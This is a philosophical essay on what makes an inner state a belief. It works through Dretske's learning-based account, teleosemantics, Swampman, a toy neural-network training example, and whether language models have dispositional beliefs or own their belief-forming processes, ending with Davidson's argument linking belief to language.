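One difficulty for Dretske's account is that a belief, such as the belief that it is raining, doesn't by itself lead to any particular behaviour. A man who believes that you have insulted him may do nothing, hit you, or start planning to embarrass you in public. Dretske's account explains why a state C causes the behaviour for which it was recruited. If C later causes something quite different, its recruitment doesn't explain that. One could say that learning recruits C for a whole role and not for one effect. Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement is then no longer a model for recruitment, and he doubts that there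 is a coherent substitute.

Ludwig's other reason is that the content arrives too late to explain why the rat presses the bar. C represents the light only once it has the function of indicating the light, and by then C already causes the pressing. The rat presses the bar because C *indicated* the light during training. Dretske answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that citing a belief's content points us towards the earlier fact. Ludwig wonders why we shouldn't just cite that fact. Dretske also can't define representation as past indication, because nearly everything that has existed for a while has indicated something and would therefore count as a representation.

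The objection about timing is serious for Dretske's project, but less serious for the idea that history determines which states are beliefs. A dent in the mud is a footprint only if a foot made it, even though it now holds water because of its shape, not its history.

### Which condition does the state indicate?

Suppose the experimenter in Dretske's example uses a switch, A, that turns on the light and also closes a second switch, B, which connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's state C indicates that the light is on. But Stich points out that it also indicates that A is closed, that B is closed, that the city's power supply is working, that the experimenter is in the lab, and that pressing the bar will bring food. Each of these is correlated with C as reliably as the light is. Stich is willing to rule out the power supply, but he finds nothing in the notion of a function for choosing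 among the more plausible candidates.

The difficulty also arises outside the laboratory. Stich imagines a dog, Fido, whose owner Clyde is usually kind but beats him when drunk. Clyde fumbles with the lock when he is drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears this. The function of Fido's inner state may be to indicate that there is a certain sound, that Clyde is fumbling, that Clyde is drunk, or that any dog that stays upstairs will be beaten.

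Jerry Fodor called the best-known version of this the *disjunction problem*, because one candidate for what the state represents is always a disjunction, an "either–or" of everything that produces it. Monarch butterflies store a poison that makes them taste foul, and viceroys are harmless butterflies that look very similar. A bird that has eaten a few monarchs learns to avoid both. The bird is mistaken when it avoids a viceroy if its state represents monarchs, but not if its state represents monarchs or viceroys.

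Lockery and Stich apply Dretske's rule that a state represents whatever explains its recruitment. Some monarchs carry no poison, and the bird learned only from the poisonous ones, so its state should represent only those. By the same reasoning, if a rat gets food only some of the times it presses a bar with the light on, its state represents only the flashes followed by food. But the rat can't tell those flashes from the others and keeps pressing on all of them, so it seems much more natural to say that it learned about the light. If we say instead that a state represents everything that triggers it, false belief becomes impossible.

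Stich adds a case in which there may be no answer to whether a bird's inner state indicates monarchs. Viceroys are common at one end of a region and become steadily rarer towards the other, where there are none. The inner state clearly doesn't indicate monarchs where viceroys are common, since a viceroy might have produced it, but it does where there are none. Nothing seems to settle where in between it starts to indicate them.

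Dretske had offered a partial answer in *Misrepresentation* (1986). Suppose an animal recognises food by its look and smell, and can learn new signs, such as the sound of someone opening a tin. At any moment we could list all the signs that would produce its inner state and say that the state represents one or other of them. But the list changes as the animal learns, while food remains what all the signs have in common, which is a good reason to say that the state is about food and not about smells. This argument resembles Bennett's argument from the variety of an animal's evidence. It helps less with the rat, because the light and the availability of food go together however many signs the rat learns.

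People's beliefs are more specific than Dretske's account allows. Lockery and Stich note that Oedipus believed Jocasta would be a good person to marry but didn't believe this of his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. A man can also believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without being able to tell a diamond from a fake, so he didn't acquire that belief by being rewarded for responding correctly to diamonds. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is useful for explaining animals' behaviour but is a poor model of human belief.

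### Natural selection as the source of functions

For Millikan and Papineau, a state can get its function from natural selection as well as from learning. Roughly, a trait's function is whatever its earlier instances did that explains why the trait spread. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. An inner state could therefore have a function, and so represent something, even if no individual ever learned to use it.

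Dretske agreed that selection can supply functions but denied that it can supply reasons. Some moths are genetically wired to turn away from the cries of a hunting bat. Unlike learning, selection doesn't change the individual. It explains why the moths alive today have this wiring, but Dretske held that it doesn't explain why any one moth has it. He took the point from Elliott Sober's example of a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any particular child can.

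Millikan can give a clearer answer to Stich's question about the rat. She asks what had to be the case for the systems that use a state to do their job in the normal way. Pressing the bar did the rat good only when it brought food, so C would be about the availability of food, and would be false if the light came on while the dispenser was disconnected. That answer may surprise a psychologist who thinks the rat has learned about the light. It also doesn't make C a belief, because C leads straight to pressing the bar and so would be a pushmi-pullyu representation, like the hen's call.

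### A duplicate with no history

*Knowing One's Own Mind* (Donald Davidson, 1987) describes a case that challenges all these theories. Lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, the tree's matter rearranges itself into an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends by name, goes home and starts writing philosophy. He has the same dispositions as Davidson, but he has never learned anything and has no ancestors, so he has no beliefs by Dretske's or Millikan's standards.

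Most people find this hard to accept. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who want a naturalistic account of the mind, in which Swampman was their main reason for not accepting theories that derive content from biological functions. Ludwig uses a less exotic case, in which you become convinced that someone, perhaps you, has existed for exactly five minutes. You would still explain that person's actions by citing reasons.

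It is less clear whether the intuition should count. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* relates the usual defence, that these are empirical theories of what representation is, much as chemistry is about what water is, and not analyses of the ordinary concept. Biologists wouldn't necessarily count Swampman as human, since he belongs to no lineage, and his chest might contain something that pumps without being *for* pumping. Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, argues that Swampman survives these objections, and opens with Jonathan Weisberg's joke that an iPhone created by a quantum fluctuation would still cost $579. A banknote created in the same way, however, wouldn't be legal tender. The dispute is over whether being a belief depends on history, as being legal tender does.

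Dretske accepted the consequence and defended it in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) with the example of an accidental duplicate of his car, a Toyota Tercel. The duplicate has something that looks like a fuel gauge, but its pointer doesn't move as the tank fills. In Dretske's own car, this would mean the gauge was broken. He argued that the duplicate's pointer isn't broken, because nobody made it to do anything.

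The example is persuasive about what malfunctioning is, but less persuasive about belief, since Swampman's inner states connect with the world. When he turns towards Davidson's house, he will get there because of those states, and it would be strange to deny that he expects to find a house. Swampman can also learn, so by Dretske's own account he will acquire beliefs over the following weeks, although nobody who knows him, including Swampman, could notice the change.

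The opposite extreme is what Schwitzgebel calls superficialism, the view that only a system's actual and potential surface matters. *Superficialism About Belief* mentions a purely behavioural version that would have to attribute beliefs even to a solid piece of balsa wood if the wood always acted and reacted exactly as a believer would. On Schwitzgebel's own version, the wood would also need the right experiences and thoughts, but not a past.

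### Training a network

A neural network gets its dispositions from training, not from a chance event such as a lightning strike, and its designers don't specify them in detail. Developers usually train it by *gradient descent*, which makes many small changes to the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly each part affects the next.

Suppose a very small network decides whether to heat a room. One of its internal signals is 1 when there is frost on the window and 0 otherwise. Another is 1 when a lorry is passing. The network multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which should be 1 on a cold night and 0 on a warm one. There is frost on every cold night and on no warm one, while a lorry passes on half the nights of each kind. Training then goes as follows:

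1. The network produces a score for each of the four kinds of night.
2. The training program subtracts each score from the correct answer to get the error.
3. It works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the squared errors.
4. It moves each weight a little in the direction that makes them smaller, and starts again.

For a network this simple, step 4 comes to

change in weight = 0.2 × the sum, over the four nights, of (correct answer − score) × signal

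where 0.2 sets the size of the steps. If both weights start at 0.1, they develop like this:

| Rounds of training | Weight on frost | Weight on lorries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The weight on lorries rises at first because the scores on cold nights are much too low, and a lorry passes on one of those nights. But that weight also raises the score on a warm night, so further training removes it. Frost ends up controlling the heating because it is correlated with cold rooms.

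This looks a lot like what happened to the rat and the sea slug. Both signals had weak connections to the output, and training strengthened the one that indicated the right thing. The explanation doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the frost signal. If the frost detector had been defective, its weight would have shrunk too, even if the developer believed it worked.

In larger networks, training also changes the weights that lead *into* the internal signals. A signal may begin as an almost random mixture of the inputs and come to indicate frost only gradually, as its influence on the output grows. The rat's state C, by contrast, already indicated the light when training began. The difference probably doesn't matter to Dretske, for the reason Lockery and Stich gave about the slug. The signal first gained influence because it correlated slightly with cold.

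Large networks may also answer Ludwig's doubt about whether anything but simple reinforcement could recruit a state for a whole role. A signal deep in such a network affects many later signals, and its effect on the output depends on their values. Gradient descent adjusts all these connections together, according to what each contributes in each case, so it can fit a state to work in many combinations, including some that never came up in training. Ludwig also worried that learning responds only to what happens at the system's surface, not to the distant conditions its states are supposed to be about. This worry still applies, because the training program has access only to the inputs and the answers somebody supplied.

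A rat can learn even though an experimenter chose the light, the bar and the food. Likewise, the fact that people choose a network's examples, correct answers and measure of error to get a device that suits them does not by itself make training a form of design. A more important difference is that the mechanism that strengthens a rat's connections is part of the rat, and its tendency to favour whatever brings food is what Dretske calls the rat's desire. The program that adjusts a network's weights is usually separate from the network, and developers switch it off when they have finished. Whether the system learned or something else shaped it therefore depends on whether we count the training program as part of the system. A robot that carried the program with it and adjusted its own weights after each mistake would satisfy Dretske more clearly, though it would be odd if so much depended on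 where a program runs.

The more awkward consequence is that identical networks can differ in whether their signals count as beliefs. If an engineer had typed 0.99 and 0.01 into the heating network by hand, it would behave exactly as the trained one does, but by Dretske's standard its frost signal would be no more of a belief than the thermostat's strip. Copies of a trained network are easier for him to accommodate, because their weights result from the original's training. A network that got the same weights from a random number generator would be the counterpart of Swampman. Someone who repairs or uses these networks would have no reason to treat them differently.

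History may also be worth knowing because it helps with prediction. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (2000), Dretske endorses the claim in his title but denies that being able to make something means knowing how it works. His son once built a television from a kit and learned next to nothing about how televisions work. Developers who train a large network are in a similar position, since they can run the training program without knowing what the network's internal signals indicate. Finding out which condition led training to give a signal its influence would help them predict what the network will do when that condition and the ones that usually accompany it no longer occur together, for instance when somebody sprays artificial frost on a window.

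### Two timescales of change

A network's weights change during training, usually slowly and over many examples. When the network is in use, its internal signals change with every input, but in most systems its weights stay fixed. Someone who says that the network has updated its beliefs could mean either kind of change.

The rat also changes on two timescales. Over many trials, conditioning connects C to the bar, and after that C comes and goes with the light. On Dretske's account, conditioning makes C the kind of state that is a belief when it occurs. The rat forms a new belief that the light is on each time the light comes on, and it doesn't have that belief in the dark, even though it has been conditioned. By analogy, training gives the heating network's frost signal its role, and the network forms a belief that it is cold, if it forms any, when frost appears on the window.

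But training can also leave something more like a standing belief. A language model trained on thousands of sentences about Paris will answer that Paris is the capital of France even when the user's question doesn't contain that information, so its weights must somehow carry it. Even the heating network's weight of 0.99 could be called a general belief that frosty nights are cold. Ramsey would have had some sympathy with this, since he took general beliefs to be habits of forming particular ones. But not every such habit can be a belief that the system uses as a premise, because the system would need a further habit to get from its premises to its conclusions.

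Budding (2025) describes an intermediate possibility in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, arguing that language models can acquire *tacit knowledge* as Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if one underlying structure is the common cause of all the responses that fall under the rule. A look-up table with a separate entry for each response wouldn't qualify. Tacit knowledge is a substantial result of training, but it needn't be belief. Stich denied that the linguist in his example believes her rule of grammar, though she may well know it tacitly.

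If the information in the weights does count as belief, the evidence clause is hard to satisfy once training stops. Suppose a language model's weights place a farmers' market on Fridays, and a user shows it a flyer saying that the market has moved to Sundays. The model may say "Sundays" for the rest of the conversation and "Fridays" in the next one, because the flyer changed its signals but not its weights. The developers could train it again, but Helton requires an ability that the believer has now, and retraining seems to be like a course in Mandarin, which gives someone an ability they didn't have before. So the stored information would fail her test, much as Sheryl's conviction does. The model's state during the conversation does better on that test, but it lasts only as long as the flyer remains in the input.

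### Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

The central question in a short exchange in *Philosophy and Technology* is what a system has while it isn't answering anything. *Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that knowledge, as philosophers have traditionally analysed it, doesn't require conscious experience. The traditional analysis requires a justified true belief and a condition that rules out being right by luck, and none of these requirements includes experience. We must therefore either accept that an AI system without experience might know things or change the analysis.

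The argument works only if such a system can have beliefs, which is the subject of the commentary *Can AI Believe?* (Carter 2024). Cangelosi (2024) replies in *Believing Bots* that AI systems can have dispositional beliefs of a kind suited to knowledge, and not just dispositions to believe.

In 1994, Robert Audi distinguished believing something from only being disposed to believe it. A woman who has never wondered whether her boiler weighs more than a teaspoon would agree at once that it does if asked. Audi would say that she had only a disposition to believe it until the question led her to form the belief. By contrast, a man who thinks plaid ties are hideous believes it even while he is asleep. If an AI system has only dispositions to believe, it knows nothing between questions, and it isn't obvious that it forms a belief even when it answers.

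Cangelosi compares AI systems' beliefs to certain human beliefs that come from perception or manipulation. In the case of perception, someone crossing a room may step around a chair without thinking about it and later be able to say where it was. Her belief about the chair seems to have been dispositional from the start, so a dispositional belief needn't begin as a conscious judgement. But she did see the chair, so one could still argue that her experience matters.

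How much the distinction matters depends on what a belief is. Representationalists describe beliefs as stored, though Schwitzgebel notes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is somewhat unclear how literally to take this. If we take it literally, Harry has a record about ties and the woman had none about the boiler. A dispositionalist must instead distinguish the two by differences in what they would do or think.

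Training history offers one way to distinguish what a language model already believes from what it is only disposed to believe. Its answer about Paris comes from training sentences that said the same thing, much as a person's memory comes from something they once read. If the model correctly adds two long numbers that never appeared together in its training, a stored answer can't explain the result, so before the question the model had at most a disposition to believe it. Many answers fall in between, because a model may combine something it met in training with something it works out when asked.

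## Whether a belief-forming process belongs to the system

Dretske thought a state's history helps determine whether the state is a belief. But even when a state is a belief, we can ask whether the believer produced it or only something inside the believer did. A detective who notices mud on a man's boots and concludes that he has been in the garden reaches this belief herself. If a surgeon had wired the same belief into her brain, she might hold it just as firmly, but it would be odd to give her any credit for it. She has *ownership* of the process that led to the belief in the first case, but apparently not in the second.

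When a thermostat's metal strip bends and the furnace starts, there seems to be no thinker to whom the process belongs. This may be a reason to deny that the thermostat has beliefs, but only if beliefs require an owner.

### Mr Truetemp

The standard example comes from Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), which *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (Sankey 2022) quotes at length. An experimental surgeon builds a "tempucomp", a very accurate thermometer combined with a computer that can produce thoughts, and puts it in Mr Truetemp's head. The device makes him think of whatever temperature a sensor on his scalp records. Truetemp knows nothing about it. He is slightly puzzled by how often he thinks about the temperature, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right. Lehrer asks whether Truetemp knows this and answers,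 "Surely not", because Truetemp has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable.

Lehrer was arguing against process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. His conclusion is about knowledge, so Truetemp may still *believe* that it is 104 degrees. He seems to believe it, since the thought would presumably keep him in the shade, and he will have a different one when the weather changes. Yet Sankey says these beliefs don't arise from Truetemp's own cognitive agency, because he plays no part in producing them. If so, a state can be a belief even when the process that produced it doesn't belong to the believer.

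The tempucomp itself only does routine updating, and if it were mounted on a wall, it would just be a thermometer. Its output becomes a belief because of what the rest of Truetemp can do with it, such as worry about heatstroke or tell a neighbour to bring the dog in.

If the device would keep Truetemp convinced that it was 104 even when the neighbour's thermometer read 70, his state would be like Sheryl's conviction about the farmers' market, and Helton would deny that it was a belief. If he would change his mind on seeing the reading, the device supplies the belief but the rest of him can remove it. This second version is the clearer case of a belief without ownership. It is also the version in which Truetemp has some part in the belief, because he could reject it and doesn't. Philosophers who disagree about ownership mostly disagree about how big a part someone must have in a belief to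 own it.

The device doesn't seem to be disqualified by being artificial. Sankey thinks an artificial component isn't enough to rule a process out, and few people would deny that someone with a cochlear implant hears for herself. He suggests instead that Truetemp lacks a skill. An archer becomes skilled through instruction and long practice, and Truetemp has had neither. That can't be the whole explanation, because people seem to own the beliefs they get by looking, even though nobody takes lessons in seeing colours.

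### Integration with the rest of the mind

John Greco holds that a process belongs to a thinker when it is part of her "cognitive character", the stable dispositions she relies on when she is trying to get things right. Palermos discusses two of Greco's examples of processes that don't qualify in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*. In one, a rare brain lesion reliably causes its victim to believe that he has a brain lesion, but this effect is at odds with everything else in his thinking. In the other, a student solves a maths problem with the correct algorithm, but she picked it on a whim and could as easily have picked a wrong one. The method would fit well enough with the rest of her thinking, but it isn't yet a habit.

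A process therefore has to be both stable and integrated. Greco thinks integration is, in general, a matter of "cooperative interaction" with the rest of the system. He says a process is less integrated if it produces few beliefs, if these have little to do with the person's other beliefs, or if they aren't affected by reasons against them.

Palermos (2021), in *System Reliabilism and basic beliefs*, illustrates this with Laurence BonJour's character Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against clairvoyance. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. If he hears a noise behind him in a dark alley, he can turn round, see nobody, and conclude that he imagined it. But nothing he sees, hears or remembers seems to affect his clairvoyance in this way.

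Daniel Breyer, who developed the account with Greco, gives a fuller list of conditions. According to Breyer (2015), in *The Structure of Cognitive Agency*, a belief is someone's own only if it results from a mechanism that

- is attuned to the truth,
- operates when she is motivated to believe the truth,
- is part of a system whose parts support each other,
- is sensitive to evidence against what it produces, and
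- is psychologically comfortable.

Breyer illustrates the last condition with Sally, a thrill-seeker who feels an urge to jump while crossing the Brooklyn Bridge. If the urge clashes with everything else she cares about, or doesn't feel like hers, she is alienated from it. Norman may be alienated from his belief about the President in the same way.

These conditions apply to mechanisms, not to beliefs. An atheist who has an overwhelming experience of God may come to believe something that conflicts with most of what she believed before, and Breyer says that the new belief can still be hers. A person can also fail the conditions without feeling any discomfort. Breyer imagines Samuel, who can't recognise his friends when they smile because the brain systems that process faces and emotions don't work together. He is unaware of this, but his agency is still impaired.

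Greco has admitted that he has "hardly presented a clear and detailed account" of integration, and Palermos thinks this left the view open to critics such as Sven Bernecker (2008). Norman's case shows why the vagueness matters. If integration only requires that someone's dispositions fit together, Norman's clairvoyance could fit with his other dispositions, and the account would imply that he has knowledge. If integration requires him to appreciate that his clairvoyance is reliable, then most people's eyesight isn't integrated, because they have never thought about whether it is reliable.

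Breyer and Greco, in their response to Bernecker, said that BonJour's story is ambiguous. One Norman has the usual evidence against clairvoyance and disregards it, so his belief isn't justified. Another is a very different creature, for whom clairvoyance works much as vision does for us, and Breyer and Greco are willing to say that he knows where the President is. A third has a clairvoyant power that isn't connected to the rest of his mind, and he doesn't own the beliefs it produces.

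Palermos finds this unsatisfying because the only difference between the second Norman and the third is Breyer and Greco's stipulation that one power is integrated and the other isn't, when the cases were meant to help us see what integration requires. Palermos proposes a more definite test with two conditions. Nothing in the person's mind should count against the belief, and her mind should be able to produce an objection if there were a problem. Norman meets the first condition only because his mind couldn't have produced an objection. That makes him blameless, but Palermos doesn't think it makes him responsible.

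This is an improvement, because one can apply it by presenting contrary evidence and seeing whether anything happens. It may also change what we should say about Truetemp. In *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, Beebe (2004) draws on studies of real people who have received new perceptual faculties to argue that Truetemp must also have undergone considerable neural and cognitive adjustment. If this adjustment had to connect the tempucomp's output with the rest of his thinking, the device may be more his own than Lehrer's story suggests.

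A machine could satisfy much of this account. Dennett's improved thermostat, with an eye and an ear as well as a temperature sensor, could use each source to correct the others. The ordinary thermostat has only one process, so that process has nothing to cooperate with.

Breyer worries that integration may describe only a well-organised mechanism. The worry comes from Gary Watson, who held that we can evaluate people as agents, and not just as complicated mechanisms, only because they have concerns and commitments. Breyer's answer relies on the condition about being motivated to believe the truth, which he, following Greco, interprets modestly as most people's default state of trying to form accurate beliefs. He leaves open whether that is enough for agency. Many machines meet the condition if it only requires that a system's processes tend to reduce its errors, but if the system must *care*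 about getting things right, then integration by itself doesn't explain ownership.

### Taking responsibility for a process

The second account starts from a theory of moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for actions over which they have "guidance control". According to Ovenden's summary in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018), guidance control requires that the process leading to the action be suitably responsive to reasons, and that the agent see herself as the agent of the behaviour such processes produce.

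The theory of guidance control is attractive for belief because it doesn't require that the person could have done otherwise. Nobody can decide to believe that it is raining in order to win a bet, but a person's beliefs may still come from a process that would have produced different beliefs if the evidence had been different. Conor McHugh, one of the philosophers who extend guidance control to belief, argues in *Attitudinal control* (2017) that we have a kind of control over our beliefs that is closely tied to our capacity for reasoning. Because we have the same control over our intentions, he thinks it is in some ways more basic than our voluntary control over actions.

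Responsiveness to reasons may be enough for agency. Simion describes a common view on which epistemic agency is easy to have, because anyone whose belief formation responds to evidence can believe for reasons. On this view, if a state satisfies a demanding version of the evidence clause, there is hardly a separate question about whether the process that formed it belongs to the system.

Miriam McCormick thinks that ownership takes more than this. Osborne, in *Doxastic Responsibility, Guidance Control, and Ownership of Belief*, quotes her account of how a person acquires it:

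1. She comes to see that her intentions and decisions affect the world.
2. She comes to see herself as someone whom others can fairly praise or blame.
3. By seeing herself as a fair target for the results of a particular process, such as ordinary reasoning, she takes responsibility for that process.
4. Her ownership then extends to what the process does in future.

Taking responsibility does not have to be a conscious act. McCormick says that people's practices can reveal that they have taken it, if they accept the expectation to keep their beliefs in line with their own judgments about what they ought to believe.

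A two-year-old who looks for a biscuit where she last saw it presumably believes that it is there. But she doesn't yet understand that other people might criticise her for her beliefs. Her parents begin to teach her this when they ask how she knows that her brother ate the biscuit, and she may come to own one way of forming beliefs before another. A dog probably never owns any. If belief required ownership, neither the toddler nor the dog would believe anything. McCormick needn't accept that consequence, because she is explaining responsibility for beliefs, not what beliefs are.

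Animals and young children qualify more easily on the integration account. A dog that hears footsteps at the door and sniffs to find out who is there uses one sense to check another.

Osborne thinks McCormick's conditions are too strict even for adults. He imagines Jane, who has a disease that gradually destroys her beliefs. Her brother John writes a program that copies them each morning and, while she sleeps, replaces any she has lost. Eventually all of Jane's beliefs are copies. She still endorses them, and they still fit her judgments and values. But they no longer come from a process she has taken responsibility for, because she doesn't know about the program. According to Osborne, people could still fairly ask her to give reasons for her beliefs.

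I agree with him about Jane, but McCormick may be able to agree too. John's program preserves what Jane's own thinking produced, much as her memory would if she were healthy. If a belief-forming process is hers, it isn't obvious that she loses ownership when someone else helps her keep the results.

Osborne's isolated society is a harder case for McCormick. Its members have beliefs and can discuss them, but they have no practice of taking responsibility for beliefs or holding each other responsible. In reply to a similar worry, McCormick says that anyone who refused to take responsibility would be cut off from most meaningful relationships. But the members of this society needn't lose those relationships, since none of their neighbours expects them to take responsibility.

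Other examples suggest that having once taken responsibility for a process is not enough to make it one's own. *Belief Ownership without Authorship* (Bayer 2014) sets out Breyer and Greco's version of the account, which requires a person to recognise herself as the source of her beliefs, to accept that others fairly credit her with them, and to have appropriate grounds for seeing herself this way. In Jennifer Duke-Yonge's sequel to the Truetemp case, Truetemp finds out about the tempucomp, learns that it is accurate, and later asks his doctors to remove it. They warn him that he will have random thoughts about the temperature for a while, but secretly leave the device in. He dismisses the thoughts, although they come from a process for which he once took responsibility. Breyer replied that Truetemp no longer owns the beliefs because he has disowned them.

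Bayer therefore changes the story so that the scientists leave the device in and erase Truetemp's memories of discovering it. He goes back to accepting his temperature thoughts without wondering about them. He once took responsibility for the process and hasn't disowned it, so on the historical account the beliefs are his. But he is now in the same position as the original Truetemp.

Breyer could require that people currently claim their beliefs as their own, but Bayer points out that hardly anyone does this continuously. He compares Truetemp to someone who read in a reliable newspaper that broccoli is healthy and no longer remembers where she read it. Many philosophers think her belief is still justified. If she can keep her justification after forgetting the source, Breyer needs to explain why Truetemp can't keep his ownership.

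Osborne's account leaves out the belief's history. He holds that a person owns a belief if she holds it for reasons she takes herself to have, or would if she thought about it, and if it reflects a judgment she is disposed to endorse. He contrasts this with the weaker sense in which a belief belongs to someone just because it is in her head. He suspects that a state not based on anything the person would regard as her reasons either isn't a belief or is one she is alienated from. Truetemp seems to be alienated from his belief. If no such state were a belief, every belief would be owned, and a theory of ownership would be part of a theory of belief.

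### Hypnosis, upbringing and training

Suppose Anna believes the tap water in her town isn't safe to drink because a hypnotist told her so while she was hypnotized. She buys bottled water, and when people ask why, she says the tap water tastes odd. Ben believes the same thing because his parents never let him drink from the tap. A language model produces the same claim because many of its training documents contained it. Assume for the moment that the model's state is a belief.

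On either account, Anna doesn't own the process that gave her the belief. It happened once, and her usual ways of checking what people tell her had no effect on it. If the hypnotist had said that the water was safe, she would have believed that instead. She also never took responsibility for being open to hypnosis. But the processes that *keep* the belief in place may be her own. If she would change her mind on seeing the water company's test results, the belief has become part of her ordinary thinking.

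Anna's remark about the taste is awkward for Osborne, who expects that beliefs implanted by hypnosis won't connect with a person's judgments in the right way. Anna sincerely thinks she has a reason for her belief. Osborne can reply that Anna doesn't believe *for* that reason, since she thought of it afterwards and would go on believing without it. To test this, someone would have to persuade her that the water tastes normal and see whether she keeps the belief.

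Hypnosis doesn't always prevent ownership. Palermos mentions a benevolent mentalist who hypnotises someone into trusting a new, reliable process only in the conditions that suit it. He accepts that the hypnotised person could be justified in using the process even before it becomes a habit. Unlike Anna's hypnotist, who gave her a conclusion, the mentalist gives the person a way of reaching conclusions that depend on the circumstances.

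Ben had no more choice than Anna, and in another family he might have grown up drinking tap water. But trusting one's parents is a stable process that affects beliefs about almost everything, and children learn to correct it, for instance when an uncle's stories turn out to be jokes. So on the integration account, the process is largely Ben's own. It would be less his own if his family had taught him to regard every doubt as disloyalty. On McCormick's account, Ben was probably too young to have taken responsibility when he acquired the belief, and her fourth stage covers only what a process does later. She could reasonably say that he owns the belief now if he would give it up once he judged that he ought to.

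The training program usually isn't part of the language model, so it is a poor candidate for a belief-forming process of the model's own. A better candidate is what the model does with the information when someone asks a question. If a user supplies a recent laboratory report, the model may weigh it against what it learned in training, which is a form of integration. But as with the flyer about the farmers' market, the correction may be gone by the next conversation, whereas Ben would remember it.

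It is less clear whether the model satisfies McCormick's account. A model may apologise when a user corrects it and say that it should have been more careful, but this is weak evidence that it sees itself as a fair target for criticism, because the text it learned from contains many apologies. Still, McCormick thinks that practices can reveal ownership without conscious endorsement. A model that reliably matched its answers to its own assessments of the evidence would have part of what she requires, though perhaps not the accompanying view of itself.

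### The argument from outside origin

An outside origin doesn't prevent a machine from owning its processes, though many people would say it does. If it did, nobody would own any beliefs, because people got their eyes and their capacity for reasoning from evolution, and most of their standards of evidence from parents and teachers.

Being natural isn't enough to make a human capacity the person's own. Palermos reports Ghijsen's suggestion that Norman's clairvoyance could be a product of natural selection, and it still wouldn't seem to be Norman's own if nothing else in his mind could affect it. Pointing out that machines have designers with purposes doesn't help much either, since John has a purpose in replacing Jane's beliefs, and Ben's parents had one in keeping him away from the tap.

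I think the best reply is that people's capacities come from outside but then correct each other. A child learns that a stick looks bent in water, that she is bad at remembering names, and that her favourite aunt exaggerates. By the time she is an adult, she has used most of her ways of forming beliefs to test the others, and has learned roughly when to trust each. This fits Breyer's point, taken from Watson, that someone can own her character without having brought it about. It also explains what is wrong in Truetemp's case without blaming the surgeon's involvement. If Truetemp compared his temperature thoughts with a thermometer for a month and learned to discount them in direct sunlight, the tempucomp would be about as much his own as his eyesight.

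This reply rules out the thermostat, which has no way to check its strip, but not machines in general. The heating controller that allows for a jammed sensor can make one such check, though only because its designer anticipated the fault. A machine that discovered on its own that one of its sensors reads high in the afternoon, and began to discount those readings, would have done what Truetemp did with his thermometer. It could do this by following fixed rules, so this kind of ownership doesn't separate believing from routine updating any more than breadth or integration did.

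An outside origin does seem to matter when the outside influence bypasses abilities the thinker already has. Anna could assess claims about drinking water, and the hypnotist bypassed that ability. Evolution and Ben's earliest upbringing didn't bypass his abilities, because they were producing them. A network's initial training is more like Ben's case, since an untrained network has no ability to assess claims. If developers later insert a single false claim directly into the trained model, they are doing something closer to what the hypnotist did to Anna. That would be a reason to deny that the model owns that state, but not to deny that it owns its other states.

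## Believing for reasons and recognising error

A machine that learns to discount a faulty sensor changes its states sensibly, but it may have no view about what the readings show. A person who sees frost on a window usually takes it as a sign that the room is cold, and she understands that she could be wrong. Many philosophers think routine updating lacks this kind of understanding, because a believer also treats evidence as bearing on what is true.

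This would be circular as a definition of belief, but it could still be a condition that every believer meets. Donald Davidson argued for a very demanding version of the condition.

### Davidson on surprise

*Rational Animals* starts with Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog puts its paws on the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought we could rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether, if the oak is also the oldest tree around, the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree around. For a person these are different beliefs, since she may not know how old the trees are. Davidson finds it hard to make sense of the question for the dog. He also doubts that the dog can believe that an object is a tree unless the dog has many general beliefs about trees, such as that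 they grow and need water.

Davidson admits that these considerations suggest only that there can't be much thought without language. To show that there can't be any, he needs a further argument:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. It has the concept of belief only if it grasps the difference between being right and being wrong.
3. It grasps that difference only if it has a language.
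4. So only creatures with a language have beliefs.

Davidson defends the first premise by considering surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and finds no coin. If he merely lost one belief and gained another, Davidson says, he could be startled but not surprised. To be surprised, he must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, so he must think that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson adds that nobody could have the large stock of beliefs that any single belief requires without being open to surprises of this kind. He claims only that every believer has the concept of belief, not that people are always thinking about their beliefs.

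The second premise rests on the concept of belief as a state that can be true or false. Anyone who has this concept understands that whether the coin is there doesn't depend on whether they think it is. Davidson allows that a creature might tell colours and sounds apart, learn, and respond to new things as it did to similar old ones without understanding this. Dretske's rat and many trained networks do as much.

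For the third premise, Davidson points out that two people can disagree about something only if each thinks of it as part of a world they share. Talking to each other is therefore enough to give them the idea that things are a certain way whatever either of them thinks. The argument also requires talking to be the only way to get that idea, and he admits he doesn't know how to show this. He offers an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground could tell the direction of an object but not its distance, because she couldn't look at it from a second position. He thinks a creature similarly needs another creature, connected to it by language, to get the idea. He calls this triangulation.

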